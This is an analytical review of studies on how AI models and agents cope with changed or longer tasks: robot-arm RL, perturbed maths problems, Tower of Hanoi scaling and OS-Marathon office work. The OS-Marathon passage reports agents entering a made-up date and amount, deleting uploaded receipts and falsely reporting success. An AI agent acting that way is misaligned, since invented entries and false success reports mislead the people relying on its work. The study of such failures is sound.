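*Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) describes a robot arm trained by reinforcement learning. The arm never saw a demonstration, so it had no demonstrated movement to repeat. The training started with Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available reasoning model with 27 billion parameters. In each round, the model looks at the camera images, reasons in words and states how far the gripper should move and turn. Ordinary control software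 then works out the joint angles and moves the arm.

An attempt receives a reward R of 1 if the simulator reports success and 0 if it does not. The training algorithm runs eight attempts at the same task from the same starting state and calculates an advantage for each:

advantage of attempt i = (Rᵢ − average R) ÷ (standard deviation of R + a small constant)

Training makes the reasoning and actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success has three times the weight of each failure, in the opposite direction. If all eight fail, they provide no training signal, so the algorithm discards them.

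This training raised the model's success rate on LIBERO from 1.6% to 74.4%. Tang and colleagues then tested it on four of the five kinds of change in LIBERO-PRO, with 2,000 episodes for each, and compared its results with published results for pi0.5.

| Change | Trained reasoning model | pi0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 96.9% |
| Instruction reworded | 73.3% | 95.8% |
| Objects restyled | 60.2% | 96.0% |
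| Objects moved | 57.5% | 20.8% |
| New task in a familiar scene | 57.4% | 0.75% |
| Average of the four changes | 62.1% | 53.3% |

The 0.75% comes from averaging rounded scores for the four suites. The results for individual tasks give about 1%, or 22 successes in 2,000 episodes. Either way, pi0.5 does much better than the reasoning model when the old movement still works and much worse when the arm has to move differently. According to Tang and colleagues, pi0.5 tends to carry out the task it learned in a scene even when the instruction asks for another. Its average of 53.3% combines two scores near 96% with two much lower ones, so pi0.5 does not fail under every kind of change.

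The reasoning model's scores also help explain the other models' near-zero results. If it can do more than half of the new tasks, most of pi0.5's failures on them cannot be due to impossible tasks or a faulty success check, assuming both studies used the same versions of the tasks. Training a fresh agent on a changed Atari game is a similar way to check that the game is playable, although the reasoning model did not train on the changed tasks.

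The comparison cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the reasoning model also has different prior training, keeps earlier rounds in its context and controls the arm through a different interface. It writes about 3,200 tokens of reasoning before each move. When Tang and colleagues set it to reason less, its score on unchanged LIBERO fell from 74.4% to 21.9%. GPT-6 Astra, which they did not train on LIBERO, scored 80.6% at its highest reasoning setting. General reasoning ability may therefore account for much of the reasoning model's advantage.

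Tang and colleagues took pi0.5's score on unchanged LIBERO from Physical Intelligence and its scores on the changed tasks from Zhou and colleagues. They did not run the model themselves, so differences in the test setup could also have affected the comparison. Isolating the effect of the training method would require training one copy of a model on demonstrations and another by reinforcement learning, then running both on the same variants. Tang and colleagues did not train a copy on demonstrations, partly because they lacked suitable data.

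Before training, the reasoning model succeeded in only 0.4% of episodes on the Long suite, too few for reinforcement learning to make much progress. The researchers therefore trained it first on the other three suites, after which it succeeded in 39.0% of Long episodes without having trained on any Long tasks.

The model's overall LIBERO score at that stage was 64.0%, which implies an average of about 72% on the three suites it had trained on. If a Long task were two such tasks in a row, with independent chances of failure, the model would succeed about 52% of the time. Its actual Long score of 39.0% is lower, but far from the consistent failure that Zhou and colleagues found when they combined two instructions. Further training that included the Long suite raised the score there to 53.2%. A third of the episodes in that later test ended because the model ran out of context, so this limit,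 rather than a poor method, may have caused some of the failures.

The trained model was also sensitive to some changes. In LIBERO-Plus, starting the arm in a different pose lowered its score by 36.5 points. Tang and colleagues later trained it on two tasks with a simulated two-armed robot, then tested it on the same tasks with a real robot it had never used. It succeeded in 18 of 30 trials, compared with 7 for the version trained only on LIBERO and none for the original model.

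The agent did much worse on the full set of 42 simulated tasks that includes those two, succeeding in only 21 of 540 episodes. Fifteen of those successes were on the two tasks it had practised. In 370 episodes it failed because it ran out of context, so this result shows little about whether it could have done the other tasks with more context.

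## Maths problems changed so that the usual method fails

The robot arms usually failed when a familiar scene came with a new instruction. Similarly, changing a few words in a maths problem may leave it looking almost the same but make the usual method fail. These tests ask language models to answer single questions, not to act as agents over several steps. They are still useful for judging agent tests because they are unusually well controlled. No earlier action can spoil a later one, there is no elaborate harness, and a program can compare the final answer with the key.

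*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, February 2025) modifies 279 problems from the hardest of the five levels in MATH, a collection of American high-school competition problems. Twelve doctoral students wrote two new versions of each problem. The simple version can still be solved by the original method, while the hard version needs a different one. Both versions had to stay close to the original wording but have a different answer, so a model could not score by repeating an answer it had memorized.

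A second annotator checked every answer, and the researchers reviewed all the problems on which o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, disagreed with the key. They also tested whether the hard versions still resembled their originals. Using each new version as a search query, they ranked the 279 originals by similarity of meaning and calculated

mean reciprocal rank = average of (1 ÷ rank of the correct original)

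The simple versions scored 0.995 and the hard ones 0.986, where 1 means that the correct original always came first. Because both were almost equally recognizable, the simple versions are a good control for the effect of rewriting a problem.

### One problem in three versions

In one original problem, ten people sit around a round table, and three of them are chosen at random to give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three were in consecutive seats. There are (10 × 9 × 8) ÷ (3 × 2 × 1) = 120 possible trios. Ten of these are consecutive, one for each person who could be in the middle, so the probability is 10/120 = 1/12.

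In a simple version, invented here for illustration, twelve people sit at the table. The same steps give 220 trios, 12 of them consecutive, so the answer is 12/220 = 3/55.

In the hard version by Huang and colleagues, the three people present in a specific order, and the task is to find the probability that the second presenter was a neighbour of both the first and the third. Order now matters, so there are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possibilities. Any of the ten people can present second, and that person's two neighbours can go first and third in either order, which gives 10 × 2 = 20 successful outcomes. The answer is 20/720 = 1/36.

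In one attempt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, listed both conditions correctly but then concluded only that the three people must be sitting consecutively, and answered 1/12. The three do have to sit consecutively, but the person in the middle also has to present second, which happens a third of the time.

Multiplying the old answer by that third gives the new answer, 1/36. The annotators required the original method to fail on a hard version, but here it needs only one more step. Whether a change breaks a method or extends it is partly a matter of judgment.

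### Accuracy on the three sets

Huang and colleagues tested 18 models, which could reason in words but not run code. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for eight of them.

| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
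| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 58.8 | 51.6 | 27.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

The newest of these models dates from December 2024, so the scores say little about how often current models make such mistakes.

The three reasoning models at the top did about as well on the simple versions as on the originals, but lost 13 to 16 points on the hard ones. MetaMath's loss, by contrast, was mostly on the simple versions. MATH has one part for training models and another for testing them. MetaMath solved 32% of the originals from the training part but only 7% of their simple versions. On the test part, it solved 5% of the originals and 8% of the simple versions. It had probably memorized solutions to particular training problems, since it solved few of them once the numbers changed.

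The paired results rule out chance as the main cause of the failures on the hard versions. O1-mini solved the original or the simple version of 274 problems but failed the hard version of 56 of them, or 20%. If a model attempted the same problems again, it would fail some that it had solved the first time, but on average that share would be no higher than its average error rate, which is about 6% for o1-mini. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed the hard version of 115 of 203 such problems, or 57%, while on a rerun it would have failed less than 40%.

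### Misapplied methods and ordinary errors

To find out why the models failed, Huang and colleagues took problems where a model had solved an easier version but not the hard one, and compared its two solutions. Some errors were ordinary, such as arithmetic slips, missed cases or gaps in knowledge. In others, the model relied on a condition from the original problem that no longer held, or used the original technique without checking that it still applied. The researchers call this second group a form of memorization, because the model has memorized a technique but not when to use it.

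From reading 20 errors, the researchers estimate that misapplied methods caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. These figures are rough, because eight errors out of 20 is compatible with a true share between about 19% and 64%. The researchers also found that misapplied methods often came with other mistakes, so correcting the method would not always have produced the right answer.

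Repeated attempts at the seating problem show how hard it is to attribute failure to one cause. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the hard version in 10 of 20 attempts, so the problem was within its abilities. Only three of the ten failures came from reducing the new condition to the old one. An evaluator who read a single failed attempt could easily have misjudged the cause of the other seven.

Another example concerns an equation with rounding, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to a whole number. The original asks for all integers n that satisfy

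⌊n²/4⌋ − ⌊n/2⌋² = 2

Even values of n give 0. An odd value, written as 2m + 1, gives m, so m = 2 and n = 5 is the only solution. The hard version changes the equation to

⌊n²/9⌋ − ⌊n/3⌋² = 2

and asks for the smallest integer n. There are now three kinds of number to consider, according to the remainder after dividing by 3. Multiples of 3 give 0. Numbers of the form 3k + 1 give ⌊(6k + 1)/9⌋, which equals 2 when k is 3 or 4, so n is 10 or 13. Numbers of the form 3k + 2 give no solutions. The answer is therefore 10.

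O1-mini answered correctly in 15 of 20 attempts. In the other five, it gave all the solutions when only the smallest was required. It had solved the new equation in those attempts too, so the equation's difficulty cannot explain the failure. The failure resembles that of the game-playing agent that crossed the whole level but ran past the coin.

Huang and colleagues interpret these answers as a sign that o1-mini remembered the original question, which was not in its prompt. But the model might also tend to list every solution it finds, even on unfamiliar problems. Asking for the smallest solution of an unfamiliar equation with two solutions would help distinguish these explanations. The example is also weak evidence of a misapplied method, because sorting numbers by their remainder works in both versions.

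Huang and colleagues also counted how many wrong answers matched the correct answer to the original problem, a check that doesn't require reading the solutions. For the three reasoning models in the table, 24 of 198 errors on the hard versions matched (12%), compared with 3 of 73 on the simple ones (4%). Some matches are coincidences, and the errors on the simple versions give an idea of how many to expect. The difference suggests that the models sometimes solved the old problem instead of the new one. The count misses cases where the old method, applied to new numbers, produces a new wrong answer.

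The models were not reciting old solutions word for word. Among the matching answers from the 18 models, the researchers found only one where the model gave identical responses to the original and changed problems.

### The original solution as an example

In a further test, the researchers showed each model the original problem and its worked solution before asking it to solve a changed version. The solution's method still works on the simple versions but fails on the hard ones, though the solution may still contain useful mathematics. The table shows how accuracy changed and, for the hard versions, how many problems each model solved only with the worked solution and how many it solved only without it.

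| Model | Simple versions (%) | Hard versions (%) | Hard problems gained | Hard problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.4 → 83.2 | 38.7 → 49.5 | 57 | 27 |
| GPT-4o | 62.0 → 77.1 | 39.4 → 43.0 | 41 | 31 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 91.0 → 94.6 | 78.1 → 79.2 | 20 | 17 |
| o1-mini | 95.0 → 95.0 | 78.5 → 78.5 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.6 → 57.0 | 27.2 → 26.9 | 31 | 32 |

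Huang and colleagues attribute the losses to models overlooking the difference between the problems and copying the example. This can cause a model to fail a particular problem, but only three of the 18 models scored lower overall on the hard versions with the example than without it.

Chance could also account for many of the losses. O1-mini solved 24 problems it had previously failed and failed 24 it had previously solved, as might happen if the test were repeated without any example. Those 24 losses are 11% of the 219 hard problems it had solved. At an accuracy of 78.5%, it could fail up to about 21% of them on a rerun. Measuring the example's misleading effect would require rerunning the hard versions without it to see how many losses occur by chance.

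In another control, 15 of the models received a random problem from the same subject, with its solution, in place of the original. On the hard versions, 14 of the 15 did better with the original. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored 49.5% with the original and 40.9% with a random problem. The mathematics in a closely related example therefore seems to help models more than the example's resemblance to the new problem misleads them. Problems that a model repeatedly solves after a random example but repeatedly fails after the original would be better evidence that the resemblance misleads.

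### Whether the hard versions are simply harder

The annotators deliberately made the hard versions require more advanced skills as well as a different method. They raised the degree of polynomials, made numbers too large for a solver to try every case, and removed symmetries that had simplified the original problems. A student who had never seen MATH would probably also do worse on the hard versions. Huang and colleagues interpret the drop in accuracy as a sign both that these problems are more difficult and that the models depend on familiar patterns of reasoning. We can't tell from accuracy alone how much each contributes.

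o1-mini failed 60 hard versions and 14 simple ones. If misapplied methods caused roughly 40% of the hard failures, as the reading of errors suggests, they would account for 24 and leave 36 ordinary errors. That is still more than twice the number of errors on the simple versions, so added difficulty probably caused a good part of the drop. The share could be anywhere from 19% to 64%, which would be between 11 and 38 of the 60 failures.

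If the models failed because they had memorized solutions to particular training problems, their scores should drop more on problems from the training part of MATH than on those from the test part. O1-mini fell by 14.6 points on the training problems and 17.4 on the test problems, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell by 15.2 and 13.0. These differences are small and in opposite directions, so they give no sign that memory of individual problems mattered much. The models may still have learned habits from many similar problems. The evidence is also limited because the test problems have been public since 2021 and may have entered the models' training data too.

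The simple versions control for several other explanations. If a model had memorized final answers, struggled with any edited problem or given answers that the grading program could not read, its score should have fallen on the simple versions too. The simple versions do not control for the length of the solution, the knowledge it requires or the difficulty of finding a new method, because they leave all of these roughly unchanged.

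One way to settle the matter would be to keep the mathematics of each hard version and remove its resemblance to the original. The seating problem could become one about a ring of ten lights, three of which flash one after another. If models solved this version more often, the resemblance must have been hurting them. A new story might also make a problem easier or harder to read, so the evaluator should disguise the originals in the same way and calculate

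harm from resemblance = (accuracy on disguised hard versions − accuracy on hard versions) − (accuracy on disguised originals − accuracy on originals)

If the hard versions are difficult only because of their mathematics, the result should be close to zero. A clearly positive result would support the explanation that models misapply familiar methods. This test would not require anyone to judge what caused each error.

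Another option is to make the usual method fail on an easier problem, as Blüml and colleagues did by stopping the cars in Freeway. Suppose only three people sit at the round table and all three are chosen. They must be in consecutive seats, so the probability is 1. The original method counts three consecutive trios, one for each person in the middle, but only one possible trio, so it gives an impossible probability of 3. A model that solves the ten-person problem but answers 3 here has applied a routine without checking it, and difficulty is not a plausible explanation for the error.

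Huang and colleagues barred the models from running code because a program that tries every possibility can solve many of the problems trivially. Agents, however, often can run code. A program that lists all the ordered trios in the seating problem would solve both the original and the hard version, so the change in wording would be solution-breaking for a model that relies on the counting formula but not for an agent that writes the program.

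### Easy questions that keep the same solution

Two studies from 2026 test a different weakness, using variants that keep the original solution. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) took 677 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, and changed either the characters' names or the number format, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". They tested three small, openly available models and counted how often each solved the original problem but failed the changed version.

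| Model | Names changed | Number format changed | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% |

These percentages cover all the problems, including those the model failed in their original form, so the loss rate among solved problems is higher. They cannot be compared directly with the drops in average accuracy on the simple versions of MATH problems, where gains offset losses. Even so, the figures for number formats are surprisingly high for such a small change. An evaluator should check that the grading program read the answers correctly before attributing all the losses to the models' reasoning.

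Han and colleagues also looked inside the models for the cause of the failures. For 60 failures per model, they replaced part of the model's internal state with the corresponding state from its successful run on the original problem, one layer at a time. This restored the correct answer in 43 of the 60 cases in Llama-3-8B, so the way that model processed the changed wording had caused most of its failures. It restored only three answers in Mistral-7B and none in Qwen2.5-7B, where the effect of the change may be spread over more of the network. All three models are far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

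The second study, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), tested 18 leading models from major developers on the 544 elementary prompts that Google announced in November. The prompts form 136 families, each with four closely related questions built from one seed question. In one published example, the model has to count the coffee mugs without steam at the front of a picture.

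The researchers report pass@4 and pass^4 for families of question variants, so the measures cover variants as well as repeated attempts. The five best models all reached 100% on family pass@4, but their family pass^4 scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, averaging 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Occasional errors could produce most of the 7.6-point gap for the five best models, even if the differences between the four questions had no effect. These models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly in a single attempt. If errors are independent, a model that is right 98% of the time would answer four prompts in a row correctly 92.2% of the time (0.98⁴), and one that is right 96% of the time would do so 84.9% of the time. Comparing four attempts at one prompt with one attempt at each of four variants would show whether the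 variants matter.

Kelly and colleagues chose simple, relatable seed questions that it would be surprising for a leading model to fail. The scores therefore do not estimate how often these models fail on everyday questions in general. The researchers published only about a fifth of the prompts, which makes it harder for developers to train models on the rest.

About 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception, where giving the models more time to reason helped much less than it did with text and symbols. A model that misses a faint wisp of steam may still have interpreted the task correctly as counting the mugs without steam. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error in the seating problem was different, because the model had all the information it needed but solved the wrong problem. A model could also answer every family of questions in *Humanity's First Exam* correctly without having to detect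 that a familiar method had stopped working.

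## Longer versions of the same task: Tower of Hanoi and repetitive office work

The hard versions of the maths problems needed more advanced mathematics as well as a different method, which made failures on them difficult to interpret. A scaled variant avoids part of this problem because it keeps the method and only adds steps. The best-known example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

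One disk takes one move. With n disks, the largest cannot move to the third peg until the other n − 1 are all on the middle one. The player therefore has to move the smaller stack out of the way, move the largest disk, and then move the smaller stack on top of it:

moves(n) = 2 × moves(n − 1) + 1

Solving the Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length, so 8 disks take 255 moves, 10 take 1,023 and 20 take 1,048,575. The individual moves don't get harder. A player can solve a puzzle of any size by alternately shifting the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

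### The collapse on larger puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) used this puzzle to test reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from R1, and OpenAI's o3-mini at two effort settings. They also tested Claude without its reasoning mode and DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning counterpart of R1. The models had to list every move and could not run code. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. A solution did not have to be the shortest, but a single illegal move counted as failure.

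Three other puzzles served as comparisons. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap sides by sliding and jumping. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. Blocks World requires restacking blocks in a given order.

On small puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and every model scored close to zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' scores began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

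The models reasoned more as the puzzle grew, but unexpectedly began to reason less near the size at which their accuracy collapsed. They mostly had plenty of their 64,000-token allowance left at that point. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude.

In a further test, Shojaee and colleagues added a recursive algorithm for the puzzle to the prompt. They expected this to help, since following a procedure should take less work than inventing one, but the collapse still came at roughly the same puzzle size. Not knowing the method is therefore an unlikely reason for the failures on the Tower of Hanoi. The researchers found the same with Checker Jumping, but the result is weaker evidence there because the algorithm they supplied tries each possible move and backtracks from dead ends. A model that followed it faithfully would still have had to search for the solution.

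### Output limits, impossible puzzles and programs

Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the collapse came mostly from the design of the test. He credits the comment largely to the model Claude Opus. One objection is that the answers became too long. At about 10 tokens per move, the solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and about 82,000 for 13, more than the models could write. In someone else's replication, a model had stopped partway, writing that the pattern continued but that it would stop there to keep the answer short.

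This does not explain the failures at 8 disks, where the full list takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that models cut long answers short before they reach it. Shojaee and colleagues responded by dropping puzzles with more than 12 disks and pointing to where the errors occurred. With 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with 10 disks, within about the first 100 of 1,023. A model that only abbreviated a correct solution would leave the list unfinished without making a wrong move that early. Abbreviation could still explain some of the drop in reasoning on the largest puzzles.

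Lawsen also pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, so the researchers had marked models wrong for failing impossible puzzles. They now use only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. The collapse remains, because most models failed with three pairs, which need only 11 crossings, and typically made a mistake by the fourth crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web and that the models saw few of them in training. If so, the models' success on smaller puzzles may have depended on familiar solutions, which would be a form of brittleness. But River Crossing also requires planning around constraints, so it may simply be harder for these models than a longer Tower of Hanoi.

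The third objection was that the models could give a correct method for solving the puzzle. Lawsen asked four models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks and reported very high accuracy, though he ran too few trials for a reliable estimate. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs probably appear in the training data, and that writing one does not test whether a model can work through the steps itself.

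Both sides have a point because they measure different abilities. A correct program shows that the model knows a method that works for any number of disks, but not that it can carry it out step by step without running code. For an agent with a computer, writing the program is a good way to solve the task, and adding disks barely makes it harder.

### Small error rates over many steps

Suppose a model that knows the right method gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and any error spoils the result. Its chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ:

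| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% | 95% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% | 66% |

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the success rate. The 99% column therefore drops from 73% to almost nothing over four extra disks. Success can collapse this suddenly even if each move is as reliable in a large puzzle as in a small one. When an agent fails a scaled-up version of any task, this is the simplest explanation other than brittleness.

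DeepSeek-R1's results fit this explanation fairly well at the point of collapse. It solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, which implies an accuracy of about 99.3% per move. At that accuracy, it would solve only about 3% of nine-disk puzzles, and 25 attempts would all fail about 43% of the time. Its collapse at nine disks is therefore not evidence of a new kind of failure.

To test whether random word choice caused the collapse, Shojaee and colleagues set R1's temperature to zero. R1 then collapsed at eight disks, one fewer than before. This makes unlucky word choices an unlikely cause, but it does not rule out occasional slips, since a model with no randomness can still consistently make the wrong move in certain positions.

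The location of the errors is harder to reconcile with a constant p. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 correct moves in a row. If its first error in the eight-disk puzzle typically came around move 50, its error rate there was between 1% and 2% per move. At that rate, it should have failed between a third and half of the five-disk puzzles. Its moves were probably less reliable in the larger puzzle, although the rule for choosing them was the same.

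Shojaee and colleagues also found it inconsistent that a model could make an error before move 50 with 12 disks after getting through more than 100 moves with 10. A few such runs would not be surprising even if the model's accuracy per move were constant. A model that averages one error every 100 moves will make its first within 50 moves about 40% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle. If the first error came consistently earlier with 12 disks across many runs, that would be better evidence against constant accuracy.

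### Errors that lead to further errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether accuracy stays constant over a long task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. Each turn, a model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. This required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when the best model, Qwen3-32B, had to answer without reasoning first, it had made an error in more than half of the tasks by turn 15.

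Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a completely correct record, the smaller models did worse than at the start, so the length of the record alone lowered their accuracy. Adding errors lowered accuracy further, even in models with more than 200 billion parameters, which handled a long but correct record almost perfectly.

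Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because training teaches language models to continue a text in keeping with what came before, including its mistakes. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have the problem, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing the earlier turns from the record reduced the effect in the other models.

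This contradicts the assumption that errors are independent, but it has a limited effect on the pⁿ calculation. If one mistake fails the whole task, the chance of success depends only on how accurate the model is before its first mistake. Errors that lead to further errors matter more when the agent can recover or when the score gives partial credit. To explain perfect runs, an evaluator should therefore measure accuracy at each step when all earlier steps were correct.

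Reasoning also allowed models to do far more in a single turn. The researchers gave models increasingly long lists of words to add up and recorded the longest list on which they were right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5, released in August 2025, managed 2,176 words, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the pⁿ model, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. Adding numbers from a list differs from tracking disks because a model can add parts of the list separately and combine the results. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that newer models will fail at the same sizes as early 2025 models.

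### A million moves, one at a time

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) reported a perfect solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. The system, MAKER, used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model with no reasoning mode or access to tools. MAKER made a separate request for each of the 1,048,575 moves instead of asking for the whole solution at once. Each request contained a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which MAKER included in the next request.

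At 99.9% accuracy per move, this would still be practically certain to fail. The system therefore asked for each move several times and accepted an answer only when it was three votes ahead of every other. If the votes are independent and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance of choosing the correct move with a lead of k votes is

chance of a correct move = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ)

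With k = 1, this is p. With p = 0.999 and k = 2, the chance of completing all the moves is about 35%. With k = 3, it rises to 99.9%, because the error rate per move falls to about one in a billion.

Voting works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake in the same place. When Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, it got no move wrong both times. In the full puzzle, a few moves caused repeated errors, and one took 18 rounds of voting to settle. The system reduced such cases by discarding answers that were unusually long or badly formatted, because these were more often wrong.

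As the number of disks grew, the models' error rates on single moves stayed about the same. This suggests that Claude became less reliable in the larger puzzle because it had to produce a long series of moves in one response and keep track of the disks throughout. The comparison is loose, since the two studies used different models and supplied different strategies. MAKER also shows only that the model could carry out a strategy it was given, though the researchers say they chose the one that language models most often propose themselves.

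The result makes it hard to infer brittleness from a model's collapse on a larger Tower of Hanoi. A model can apply the rule correctly in a 20-disk puzzle and still be unable to write out a long solution in a single response. The model succeeded partly because the software around it kept the record short, supplied the current position and checked each move before the next one.

### Expense reports with more receipts

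In office work, as in the Tower of Hanoi, a longer task often repeats a short procedure. *OS-Marathon* (Wu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) used 100 such tasks to test agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. An agent might have to enter a stack of receipts into an expense form, mark a set of exam papers or file an insurance claim for several bookings. Each task starts with some preparation, repeats a procedure for each of N items, and ends with a part such as submitting the form.

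Most tasks take people between 50 and 200 steps. Wu and colleagues put the tasks that people complete within 100 steps in a Lite tier and those that take 100 to 200 in a Pro tier. The tiers contain different tasks, so length would not necessarily be the cause of a lower score on Pro. To isolate length, an evaluator would have to give an agent the same expense report with, say, 1, 5 and 20 receipts.

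The table shows the average scores of the leading agents and a group of people across all 100 tasks. One score is the share of individual entries they got right, and the other is the share of whole items, such as receipts, that they entered without any errors. AgentS2.5 and UiPath are systems that let a model control a computer, whereas GPT-5.4 can control one directly.

| | Entries correct | Whole items correct |
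|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.3% | 51.4% |
| AgentS2.5 with GPT-5 | 33.5% | 23.4% |
| UiPath with Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.9% | 16.4% |
| People | 88.4% | 80.5% |

At these rates, if errors on different items were independent, GPT-5.4 would complete a report with five receipts without an error less than 4% of the time, and people would do so about a third of the time. But the scores don't establish that agents could handle a single receipt and failed only because there were many. In one run, AgentS2.5 made a mistake that it would also have made on a report with one receipt. It clicked "Upload Receipt" on its second step, before it had opened any receipt, and later entered a made-up date and amount.

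Other failures did depend on length. Wu and colleagues found that agents that could process a single item correctly often stopped before finishing all the items, and that they worked through them in no planned order. The pⁿ model does not describe this kind of failure, because the agent made no mistake in the steps it took. An agent that stops after 12 of 20 receipts may have lost track of the count, or it may have learned from shorter tasks to stop after a certain amount of work. It may also have reached a limit set by the harness, since the agents worked within budgets matched to human performance. An evaluator can distinguish these causes by recording why each run ended and how many items were left.

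Splitting up the work had made the million-move solution possible, but it lowered accuracy on the office tasks. When the researchers added a coordinator to AgentS2.5 that gave each item to a new agent, the share of correct items fell from 25.3% to 16.0%. In one run, the first four receipts went well, but the fifth agent deleted uploaded receipts that it wrongly believed to be incorrect, could not find the file again and gave up. The next agent found a form whose number fields were already full, concluded that it only had to upload a receipt and reported success.

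MAKER checked each move by voting before passing on the new position, whereas each office agent inherited whatever the previous one had left on the screen. Mistakes left in the work itself can spread without appearing in an agent's record of the conversation, as they do when an agent has to extend its own faulty code. Removing earlier turns from the record, which helped in the running-total test, would not correct mistakes already in the form.

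A human demonstration was more effective. Wu and colleagues recorded a person processing a few items and showed the agent the relevant part at each step. The share of correct items rose from 25.3% to 41.2%, and from 40.0% to 60.4% on business tasks such as expense reports. Supplying the method had made little difference in the Tower of Hanoi. The improvement on office work suggests that many failures there came from using the wrong procedure, not just from slips in the right one, although the demonstration may also have helped the agent keep track of its progress.

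### Half-lives and time horizons

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people. It fits a curve to an agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths to estimate the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, which it calls the agent's 50% time horizon. The longer tasks are different tasks rather than more repetitions of the same procedure.

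Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work. This is the pⁿ model with minutes in place of steps. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of t minutes is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The horizon then works like a radioactive half-life, with the success rate halving for every additional h minutes of task length. Ord argued that this pattern would make sense if longer tasks had more subtasks and failing any one of them meant failing the whole task.

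Under this model, the success rate is 80% when t = h × log₂(1.25), or 0.32h, so the 50% horizon should be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon. METR's early measurements showed a larger gap. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) reported 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. On the same original set of tasks, METR later measured a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a ratio of almost 11. On a revised set, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes, before a correction in March that reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%.

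Ord withdrew his proposal in February 2026 after a reanalysis with a more flexible curve. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he concluded that agents probably become less likely to fail in each successive minute. They would therefore fail more often on short tasks and less often on long ones than if the risk were constant.

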